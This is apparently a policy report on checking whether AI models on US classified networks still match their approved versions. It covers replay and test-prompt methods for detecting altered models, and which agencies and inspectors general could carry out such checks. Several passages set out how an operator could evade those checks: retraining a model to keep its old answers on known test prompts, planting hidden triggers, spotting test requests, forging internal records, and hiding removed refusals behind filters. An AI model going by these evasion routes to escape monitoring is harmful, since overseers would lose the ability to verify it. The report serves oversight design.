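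Retraining a model on one subject can still change its answers on others. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 programming examples, and their test detected the change more than half the time from how the model continued Wikipedia passages. A contractor who trained a model on a few thousand files about Americans might likewise alter its answers about geography. Lawful retraining would also alter answers, so testers need to record new reference answers for each approved version.

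### Prompts that sit on a knife edge

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*) looked for prompts whose output changes when the model is altered very slightly. A model ranks the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and with randomness turned off it picks the highest-ranked one. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, a tiny change in the weights can change which one it picks.

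To find such prompts, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. They later sent the chosen prompts again and compared the new answers with the earlier ones. The method detected small changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only tests, and the researchers tried it on 131 services.

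This approach suits air-gapped networks because testers can record the answers when they approve the model, so the inspector does not need a reference copy. Mathematically, when two tokens are exactly tied, almost any random change to the weights becomes detectable as sampling randomness falls to zero. But a change need not be random. A contractor who knew the prompts could train the altered model to keep its old answers, so testers should keep the prompts secret from the operator until the test.

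### Replaying logged answers

An inspector can also select past answers from the operator's system and check whether the approved version would have produced them. This covers the weeks between visits, and the operator cannot predict which answers the inspector will select.

Repeating a question and checking for the same answer doesn't work well. The rounding differences that make training hard to repeat also vary with how many requests the chips are handling, and a small difference can change one word and then the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests with randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services and found that the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

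Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking one token at a time. A computer generates a model's apparently random choices from a starting number called a seed. The inspector needs this seed, the logged question and answer, and the approved weights. At each position, the reference copy uses the logged text up to that point and the same seed to calculate which token it would choose next. If that token matches the logged one, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the copy's choice and the logged token. Rounding usually causes small gaps, while a different model causes larger ones. Because the copy always continues from the logged text, an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

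In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched. The method separated a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Some subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because even a faulty setup often matches on more than 95% of tokens. Checking an existing answer is usually three to five times as fast as writing one, so an inspector could check a large sample without many extra machines.

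A removed refusal would probably leave a different pattern, with high scores on the first few tokens, where the approved version would decline but the log contains the start of a helpful answer. Given that opening, the reference copy might well continue as the log does, so an average over the whole answer could hide the difference. The inspector should therefore look at the highest scores too. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped them catch occasional software faults, but they did not try the method on removed refusals.

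The seeds should follow a fixed rule, such as a hash of the request number. An operator free to choose them could try many seeds until the approved version reproduced an answer from the altered one. The operator could also rerun a question on the approved version and log the new answer. To catch this, the inspector can again compare the log with the answers in users' files.

Newer software may make exact replay possible. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have adopted methods that remove much of the variation. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that produces bit-for-bit identical results for the same model, settings and prompt. If an agency used such software and gave the inspector matching hardware, even one different token would need an explanation. The agency would have to install the software before producing the answers to be checked.

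Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the running system saves a compressed record of its internal calculations. With that record, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. But an operator could have the altered model write an answer and then run the approved model over the text to create a convincing record. Running both models would wipe out the savings for a dishonest company trying to cut costs, but an agency hiding a change in what the model refuses to do might accept the expense.

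### Requirements inside the air gap

| Method | What the inspector needs | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated multiple-choice questions | Counts of the approved version's answers | A user account with the approved settings |
| Nearly tied prompts | The approved version's earlier answers | An account that can turn randomness off |
| Counting improbable answers | A reference copy and a machine to run it | The text of questions and answers |
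| Replay with seeds | A reference copy, preferably on similar chips | Logged questions, answers, seeds and settings |

The multiple-choice method is the easiest to bring into the network. Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 reference answers for each model, but the counts would fit on a sheet of paper. A reference copy of a terabyte model needs one or two large servers, which must be inside the network if the logged questions are classified. The inspector should also check the copy's hash against the manifest. Otherwise, an operator could supply the altered model as the reference, and every comparison would pass.

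Token probabilities, which show the likelihood the model assigned to each word, would give the inspector more evidence than text alone. Cai and colleagues found them the strongest evidence among the software methods they studied, although the values varied slightly between machines. Many commercial services don't release them. The operator of a classified system could turn them on for an inspection, but the operator could also send the inspector values from an approved copy of the model rather than the one being inspected.

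Reading the logs may be harder to arrange than running the machines, because an agency will not want an outsider to read thousands of requests about its operations. A replay program could show the inspector only the scores. Someone with permission would still have to read the requests behind the few answers with very high scores.

### Removed refusals and hidden triggers

The experiments support the first three rows of the next table. The last two rows are inferences from how the methods work, since the main experiments tested other models, compression, ordinary retraining and wrong settings.

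| Change | New test questions | Replay of logged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another model answers everything | Very likely to detect it | Very likely to detect it |
| Another model answers a tenth of requests | Depends on the method and how similar the models are | Likely if the sample includes enough of those answers |
| Compression to 4 bits | Likely with a good statistical test | Very likely within a few hundred tokens |
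| Removed refusal | Likely if the questions cover the right subject | Likely if the sample includes a request the approved version would refuse |
| Hidden trigger | Unlikely unless it also affects ordinary answers | Likely only if the sample includes a triggered answer |

In the earlier example, secret retraining cut refusals to compile political files on Americans from 184 of 200 requests to 9, a drop any inspector would notice without statistics. But if the contractor removed the refusal for only one political movement, and four of the 200 questions mentioned it, refusals might fall only to 180, which is well within ordinary variation. Even a fall to 172 would be slightly too small for a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate to detect. Auditors can ask hundreds of questions about each group they worry about, but this only helps if they think to include the affected group.

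A filter can also hide a change to the model. Ansari found that further training can remove a model's internal safeguards while external controls remain in place. If a filter still blocks the test questions, users see no difference, even though the model would now answer them without the filter. The agency could then exempt one office from the filter, giving it a model without those safeguards. Auditors should therefore test the model's refusals both with and without its filters.

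An altered model may seem normal unless a request contains a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that makes the model behave differently. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 requests, a random sample of 10,000 logged answers would have only about a 10% chance of including a response to it. The training that created the trigger might also shift the model's ordinary answers, as programming examples did in the Llama experiment, but a careful contractor would try to prevent that.

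### Recognizing a test

Cai and colleagues warn that a provider can recognize known test prompts and send them to the genuine model while giving everyone else a cheaper one. An account that asks for a color 50 times in a row would be easy to spot on a classified network. The inspector can spread the questions across many real users' accounts, mix them with ordinary work and write new ones for each visit. Replay avoids much of this problem because the users' own requests serve as the test.

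The model may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. A retrained model might refuse a short, tidy request about an invented person but comply when the same request comes with a real case file and an analyst's notes. The contractor could train it to do this deliberately, or the behavior could arise unintentionally because the new training examples all looked like real files. Auditors would need to base their questions on the agency's work, including its typical documents and abbreviations, and much of that material is classified.

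## Who has the clearance to inspect, and who decides whether they get in?

Several American organizations employ people who could inspect a model on a classified network. All of them would need the executive branch's permission to enter, and no agency has publicly assigned any of them to compare running models with approved versions. Many AI engineers could hash a model's files and ask it test questions, but getting those engineers into the building is harder than the technical work.

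### Five permissions

An inspector needs a personal clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and an official decides whether to grant the clearance. Top-secret cases averaged roughly eight months in early 2025. The government normally clears only US citizens, and a foreign citizen can at most get limited access to secret material, which rules out many AI researchers. Access to intelligence from sensitive sources requires separate approvals, and the NSA and CIA usually also require a polygraph test.

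Unless the inspector is a government employee, their employer needs a facility clearance too. A company can't apply for one without a sponsor, which must be an agency or cleared contractor that needs it for classified work. An auditing firm that no such sponsor wants to hire therefore can't start the process. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. At that pace, an evaluation company that began in December 2026 would finish in June 2028, and the Pentagon might have replaced its models several times by then.

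The office that holds the information then has to agree that the inspector has a need to know. If the model serves a special access program, the inspector also has to be on that program's access list, and the managers of some programs may not acknowledge that those programs exist. A security officer also has to approve any laptop, disk or cable that the inspector brings. No published standard sets a deadline for these three decisions.

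Suppose an engineer with a top-secret clearance comes to inspect the model that no longer refuses to compile political files on Americans. The office that ordered the retraining could say that the engineer needs to see the server's security settings but not its model files. That would be a normal use of the need-to-know rule, and the engineer might never learn why the office withheld the model files.

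### Withdrawing permission

The executive branch can also revoke these permissions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced control of clearances to the president's role as commander in chief, and judges have since generally been reluctant to second-guess individual decisions.

In an April 2025 memo, President Trump revoked the clearance of Christopher Krebs, a former head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The memo also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked, pending a review. An auditing firm could reasonably conclude that all its staff might lose their classified work over one unwelcome finding.

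Anthropic's experience was similar, although the government acted against its products and contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic while the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were in force, and the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk before March 2, 2026. Three days before that date, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Judge Lin ruled for the company six months after that order.

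Government staff can also lose access to a model. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico's unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed it.

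The executive has this control for good reasons. An inspector who can read a model's logs could learn the names of informants or the targets of an operation, and officials have to be able to remove a suspected spy the same day. But the same power lets an agency remove an honest inspector. A rule could require the agency to name a cleared replacement within, say, two weeks and to report each removal to someone outside the agency. The agency could still keep spies out, and repeated removals would be visible.

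### The Commerce Department's testing center

The most obvious candidate for inspector is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal center that already tests frontier models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department.

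In May 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements "support testing in classified environments."

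Readers could easily take that phrase to mean that the center does more than it does. Evaluators need a classified room to ask a model questions that draw on secret knowledge, such as details of weapon design. They can ask them of a copy that the developer supplies, and never see the copy that military staff use. Developers also often give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that it can measure what the models can do. Answers from such a copy would be a poor reference for a deployed model that is supposed to refuse certain requests. The center could fix this by also recording the hashes and refusals of the version that goes to the government.

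The center's independence has weakened. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The center has no permanent director. One was fired within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Closer ties to the White House might bring it more money and influence, as some people think, but they would also give outsiders even more reason to ask whether the center could publish a finding that embarrassed the president.

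### The NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified systems. It probably has the best combination of access and technical skill of all the candidates. Its AI security group is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026).

Its newest task concerns unreleased models. In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out turning it into a licensing requirement. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish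 the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

This work covers how dangerous a new model is, not whether an agency later altered its copy. The NSA's older role as the manager of security for classified systems may give it a better basis for checking for such changes. A 2022 presidential memorandum allowed the NSA's director to issue binding security directives to other agencies. In principle, such a directive could require every agency to hash its models monthly and send the results to the NSA.

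But the NSA is also a customer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wants "access to all the models", partly to adopt new technology faster, as ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reported. The agency is setting up an AI mission center, which ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) expected to be fully operational in January 2027. When the NSA runs the model, its security staff would be inspecting their own agency. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so its director answers to the defense secretary, whose staff might have ordered the change.

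### The Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office has stronger legal protection than the other candidates. The Senate confirms the director, who reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The director has a legal right to any Defense Department records the job requires, and the president must give Congress the reasons for dismissing a director.

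Despite these powers, Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He said the change would save a projected $300 million a year and make the forces more efficient. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices before a government-wide pause that November, and its staffing has since partly recovered.

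The office's mandate is also a poor fit for AI models. Its main leverage is that a major weapon program generally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. A language model that arrives through a cloud contract has no production stage to delay, and may not count as a major program. The office also has no authority over the CIA. Still, Congress could add classified AI models to the director's duties without creating a new agency, and the director's right to records would then cover the manifests and logs that an inspector needs.

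### Three of ten posts

On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that only three of the ten authorized positions in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division were filled in February. Officials did not expect to fill the rest while the division's parent office was being reorganized.

The division's parent is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, a 2021 memo made the office's chief the department's senior official for AI. The office now reports to Emil Michael, who argued the department's case against Anthropic. Anyone in the division who criticized a model's deployment would be criticizing work that Michael oversees.

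Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. GAO warned that without a charter the council might stall again and leave components to interpret the guidance inconsistently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the vacancies, but had done neither by October 22. GAO also lists as open an earlier recommendation that the department put someone in charge of determining who belongs to its AI workforce.

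GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI, one of which encourages monitoring. But officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. Ten selected projects can't represent all 300. The survey also covered targeting and surveillance tools and other kinds of AI, so it gives no figure for language models on classified networks.

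Filling the seven vacancies would help the division with guidance and training, its main work, but would not make it an inspectorate. It has three people for more than 300 projects, or over 100 each, and a full staff of ten would still have over 30 each. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo, not a binding department instruction. The division therefore could not use them to compel access to a data center.

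### Laboratories, research centers and private evaluators

The Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, employ computer scientists with security clearances, run classified supercomputers and have long experience with secrets. In 2025 Los Alamos installed an OpenAI model on a supercomputer that then moved to a classified network, so its staff have handled a commercial model's weights behind an air gap. The laboratories and the Pentagon answer to different cabinet secretaries but the same president. The laboratories have no general right to inspect military systems and normally do such work when another agency asks and pays for it.

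Federally funded research and development centers are private organizations, mostly nonprofits and universities, that work for the government under long-term agreements. RAND and MITRE run several of them, and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute. Federal rules give these centers unusual access to sensitive government and company data and in return require them to avoid conflicts of interest. Both rules make the centers well suited to comparing several developers' models. But each center has a sponsoring agency that reviews at least every five years whether it still needs the center, so a center that inspected its own sponsor would risk its main source of income.

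Private evaluators could add people with more recent experience of frontier models. Scale AI, for example, developed a 600-question chemistry test with the federal center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. But Scale is not neutral, since it won a Pentagon contract in 2025 to build AI planning tools and Meta bought 49% of it the same year.

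The table compares the candidates for checking a model that the Pentagon runs. The judgments in the last two columns are inferences from each body's mandate and funding.

| Candidate | Current work on AI models | Likely access | Independence from the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's center | Tests models for developers and agencies | Classified testing, but no known right to inspect deployed copies | Moderate, though close to the White House |
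| NSA | Tests hacking ability and secures classified systems | Strong | Weak, because it is part of the department |
| Operational test office | Tests weapons and other major systems | Strong legal right to records | Moderate, with a director who reports to Congress |
| National laboratories | Research and testing on request | Good once invited | Moderate, with a different department in charge |
| Federally funded research centers | Research and advice for sponsors | Good once invited | Weak if the Pentagon is the sponsor |
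| Cleared private evaluators | Testing under contract | Depends on a sponsor | Depends on who else pays them |

No single candidate is strong on every criterion, but a joint team could be. Specialists from a national laboratory could inspect the machines, using hashes and test questions that the Commerce Department's center had recorded at approval. If the Energy Department ran the model, specialists from outside the department would have to inspect it. Inspectors general and GAO, whose powers come from statute, could borrow the same specialists. A team drawn from two departments would make it harder for one cabinet secretary to arrange a false result, but would offer little protection against a president who controls both.

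### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who come from independent organizations and work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, six companies then signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for an external auditor at each.

Neither promise appears to extend to classified deployments. Both deal with how a company develops and controls its own models. Anthropic also can't give an auditor access to the models it has delivered, because it doesn't have that access itself. An evaluator who wanted to join OpenAI's cleared staff would need all five permissions from the government.

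Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, according to NDTV Profit, but Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which supply much of the government's cloud computing, were not on the list. This leaves another gap, because an auditor at OpenAI would have no right to the records of a data center that one of those three companies runs.

An embedded evaluator could still help on the company's side of the air gap by watching the company compute the hashes of a government edition on the day it ships, testing that edition, and keeping a signed copy of the results. If a refusal were later found missing, the operator would have a hard time claiming that the model had arrived without it. The evaluator might need a clearance even for this work if the company trained the edition on classified material.

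It is uncertain how long outside evaluators would stay. The Associated Press noted that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or end the arrangement. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord.

### How the Air Force cross-checks nuclear weapon software

The military already has independent specialists examine some of its most secret software. Air Force rules require a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis for software that could affect the arming, launch or release of a nuclear weapon. The practice grew out of the Minuteman missile program during the Cold War.

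A team that had no part in writing the software analyzes it. The team is often a cleared contractor, usually paid by the program office that wants the software. The analysts start from a short list of things that must never happen, such as a launch without an authorized order. They work out which parts of the program could contribute to each one, then read that code, run it in simulations and try to make it fail. They treat the developer as a possible adversary, so they also look for instructions planted on purpose.

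Strict controls also cover who may handle the approved program, the analysts' tools and their results, so that nobody can swap the program after the analysis. An AI inspector would want similar safeguards, including a signed manifest and someone to watch the loading.

The program office cannot approve its own software. The Air Force Safety Center reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify the design as safe. If it refuses, the Air Force may not use the software with nuclear weapons. The center is part of the Air Force but independent of the program. No independent official is publicly known to have equivalent authority over AI models on classified networks.

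The cross-check shows that secrecy and cost don't rule out an independent examination. The custody rules and the power to refuse certification could carry over to AI models almost unchanged.

The analysis used for missile software would not carry over to AI models. A specialist can read the instructions in a missile's program, and an unauthorized launch is easy to define. An AI model's weights contain no line specifying when to refuse, and people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Analysts would have to rely mainly on test questions. Missile software also changes rarely enough for a long analysis of each version, whereas the Pentagon replaced most of its Anthropic models within months.

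The Air Force also wants the cross-check to succeed. An accidental missile launch would benefit nobody in the service, so the program office has a strong incentive to give the analysts the real code. An agency that had deliberately removed a refusal from a model would want the inspection to fail, and could start by deciding that the inspectors had no need to know.

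## What can inspectors general examine, and who can stop them?

An inspector general can demand almost any record a US agency holds, including records about a model on a classified network. The head of the agency can stop the inspection on national security grounds but must then notify Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without the notice the law requires.

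Inspectors general audit and investigate the agencies they work in, and report to both the agency's head and Congress. For classified AI models, the most important are those of the Defense Department, the CIA and the intelligence community. The intelligence community's inspector general covers programs under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Some of those agencies, including the NSA, also have their own inspectors general.

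### Access and subpoenas

Under the general law, inspectors general get timely access to all records available to their agency "notwithstanding any other provision of law", with some exceptions, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §406*. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (section 3033 of Title 50) gives the intelligence community's inspector general more specific powers. This official can question any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors, and can enter any place the agency occupies after giving the agency's head reasonable notice.

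Section 3033 also bars an office from withholding a file from this inspector general solely because of its classification or compartment (an access limit beyond the ordinary classification levels). An office could keep an outside engineer away from a model's files by denying a need to know, but it would need a better reason to refuse the inspector general. Section 3517 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code gives the CIA's inspector general "direct access to all records" about the agency's programs, but it has no similar sentence about compartments.

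Inspectors general can subpoena companies but not agencies. If a developer refused to hand over its manifest or reference hashes, an inspector general could subpoena them and ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A subpoena could suit a developer that wanted to cooperate but was afraid of angering its customer. The Defense Department's inspector general can also compel testimony from people outside the federal government, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice.

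Inside the agency, an inspector general has a right to records and interviews but depends on the agency's head to enforce it. An administrator who refuses to cooperate can be fired, and a contractor can lose its contract. In the intelligence agencies, the director or other senior officials make those decisions, so these penalties don't deter a refusal that the director ordered.

### The power to stop an inspection

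All three agency heads can forbid an inspection before it starts or halt it partway through. The rules for the Defense Department are in section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code.

| | Defense Department | Intelligence community | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the work | Defense secretary | Director of National Intelligence | CIA director |
| Permitted reason | Necessary to preserve national security interests | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | Necessary to protect vital national security interests |
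| Limited to certain subjects? | Yes, five kinds of information | No | No |
| Notice to Congress | Inspector general reports the order within 30 days, and the secretary gives reasons within another 30 | Director gives reasons within 7 days | Director gives reasons within 7 days |

The Pentagon's five kinds of information are sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The list clearly covers a model that summarizes intelligence reports, and its last category could cover most other models on a classified network. The secretary can also block access to particular information while letting the rest of an audit continue.

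If a defense secretary stopped an audit on March 1, the committees might not hear of it until March 31 or learn the reasons until April 30. A CIA director who did the same would have to give the committees reasons by March 8, and the agency's inspector general could send them a rebuttal. None of the three sections sets a penalty for missing these deadlines or gives the inspector general a way to appeal.

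These powers are not new. The intelligence director's power had the same wording in November 2019, as shown in the Legal Information Institute's copy of the law, *50 U.S. Code § 3033* (2019). PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*, a September 2026 summary of the Pentagon's rules, describes the same five kinds of information.

The public may never learn that an agency head used the power, because the notices go to congressional committees and can be classified. In one known case, Attorney General Janet Reno used a similar power at the Justice Department in 1998 to delay publication of her inspector general's report on alleged links between the CIA and cocaine trafficking. She cited law enforcement concerns, and the department released the report about six months later.

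An agency could also stall an inspection without a formal order, for example by taking months to answer requests. If the inspector general of the intelligence community or the CIA has tried every alternative and still can't obtain significant documents, they must report this directly to the congressional intelligence committees. Both must also certify twice a year whether they had full access to the information they needed.

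### Complaints from inside

An inspector general would be much more likely to examine a particular model if someone who worked on it complained. Employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors have a protected way to send a complaint to Congress through an inspector general. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §416* describes a similar route for intelligence staff elsewhere, including at the Pentagon's agencies.

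The complaint has to involve an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a lie to Congress about such an activity. A disagreement over public policy doesn't qualify. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency's director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

This route might help a cleared OpenAI engineer who found that the running model did not match the company's records. If OpenAI were a contractor to an intelligence agency, the engineer could report the mismatch without breaking secrecy rules. Even someone not cleared for the information could lawfully give it to the intelligence community's inspector general by following the proper security procedures.

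In 2019 the executive branch blocked this route for several weeks. A whistleblower complained to Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting intelligence director. Maguire consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that he did not have to forward the complaint because the call was not an intelligence activity under his authority. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and the administration released it in late September under heavy public pressure. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

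In March 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so Justice Department lawyers can't overrule that decision the way they overruled Atkinson's. That December Congress broadened the definition to cover intelligence activities "of the Federal Government".

The director still has to pass the complaint on, however, and a whistleblower can't go to court if the director doesn't. The law lets a whistleblower contact the committees directly if the inspector general rejects the complaint or sends it on inaccurately, but doesn't clearly allow this when the director ignores a credible one. A whistleblower who contacts the committees directly must notify the director first and follow the director's security instructions. The whistleblower can still tell a committee that a complaint exists, and the inspector general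 can report the dispute with the director.

### An imagined inspection

In the running example, a model refused 184 of 200 requests to compile political files on Americans before it was secretly retrained, and 9 of 200 afterward. Suppose an engineer working for a contractor helped with that retraining at an intelligence agency. On June 1 she reports it in writing to the intelligence community's inspector general and confirms that she wants Congress to know.

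The agency argues that deciding what its model refuses is a policy matter. The inspector general disagrees, because the complainant also described a request for files on named political activists, which could show an abuse. The inspector general's office must decide by June 14 whether the complaint is credible, and the Director of National Intelligence must forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within a week of receiving it. The committees could therefore learn of the allegation before anyone has measured the model's files.

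The agency's own inspector general may also want the case. If the two offices can't agree on who should take it, the Director of National Intelligence and the agency's head decide, so the agency under suspicion has a say in choosing its inspector.

The inspector general then asks for the manifest, the log of model loads and a list of servers. The agency has to provide them unless the director stops the inspection. The inspector general also subpoenas the developer for the hash of the government edition it delivered, which is b27e. The developer cannot supply the reference hash for the running model, e65a, because cleared testers recorded it after later changes to the model. If those testers work for another government agency, the inspector general can only request the hash, not subpoena it.

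Few auditors know how to compare two language models, so the office needs outside specialists. It can hire private experts by contract if it has the money and they can get clearances. It needs the Director of National Intelligence's agreement to borrow specialists from a national laboratory as a favor. The CIA's inspector general has not needed the CIA director's permission to request that kind of help since 2010, when Congress removed the requirement.

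The visit itself requires "reasonable notice", which could give staff time to restore the approved model. But the engineer has given the inspector general the new file's hash, c118, and the serial numbers of the servers that used it. If those servers now hold the approved file, e65a, the inspector general can search the logs for the change and question the people who made it.

In this case, the specialists find c118 still running on 12 servers and confirm that it refuses only 9 of the 200 requests. The inspector general immediately reports this as a serious problem, and the director has seven days to send the report and any comments to the committees. The report recommends that the agency restore the approved model and tell everyone who relied on the old audit.

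The inspector general cannot withdraw a system's authorization to operate, switch off a server, or order the agency to do either. If the records suggest a crime, the inspector general must inform the attorney general, who decides whether to prosecute and also answers to the president.

The agency replies that the retraining was lawful because the refusal had blocked counterintelligence work. It then retests the model and makes c118 the approved version, so the next inspection would find a perfect match. But the committees now know that the refusal is gone, and the inspector general's next regular report must state whether the agency has completed the recommended corrections.

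The director could have stopped the inspection on the morning of the visit. The committees would then have received the complaint and the director's reasons, but no evidence of what was on the servers.

### Published work on AI

The Defense Department's inspector general has reported on AI for several years. A June 2020 audit examined how the department governed and protected its AI data and technology. It found that the department had not finished its governance work and that some military organizations and contractors did not consistently apply ordinary security controls, such as strong passwords. In January 2022 the office reported on how officials monitored the contract for Project Maven, the forerunner of the Pentagon's current intelligence platform.

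These reports examined management, contracts and security. Both appeared before large language models began to be deployed on classified networks in 2024, so neither could have compared a deployed model with its approved version. Any such comparison since then could easily have stayed secret, because the CIA inspector general's twice-yearly reports are classified by law and the intelligence community's inspector general publishes an unclassified one only "as appropriate".

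The earlier reports still show that the Pentagon's inspector general can examine sensitive AI projects and publish some findings. A first audit of a running model could be much narrower than either report, because it would only need to check a random sample of servers against the manifest. A public version could give how many servers were checked and how many matched, without naming the model's users.

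### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two of the cabinet agencies that had one. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Among those dismissed was the Defense Department's Robert Storch, who would have been responsible for auditing the Pentagon's classified models.

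Congress had tried to prevent this kind of dismissal in 2022. Presidents already had to give Congress 30 days' notice and their reasons. After Trump dismissed several inspectors general in his first term citing only a loss of confidence, Congress required "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law&Crime recounted. Storch and seven others sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had violated the law but declined to reinstate them. She wrote that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

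FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reported that Reyes also noted Trump could give proper notice and dismiss the inspectors general again. She did not decide whether the notice law is constitutional, according to *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, a statement by Greenblatt, a former inspector general who had chaired their council. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the case as ongoing in August 2026.

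Hashing all the files on 500 servers takes about 28 hours with one device, so an inspector general given 30 days' notice of dismissal could finish the measurements and send the results to Congress. If the dismissal is immediate, the inspector general's staff remain, but the operator may have time to restore the approved files while a successor decides whether to continue.

The rules for the CIA and the intelligence community make it harder for the president to handpick that successor. The inspector general's chief deputy normally takes over. The president can choose someone else, but only a senior employee with recent experience in an inspector general's office. The president must also give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. An acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job still has a reason to avoid angering the president.

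The official who can stop an inspection may also be temporary. Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence on June 3, 2026, according to Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026). This gave Pulte the authority to halt the work of the intelligence community's inspector general, although the Senate had not confirmed him for the intelligence job.

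### May Congress protect a watchdog from the president?

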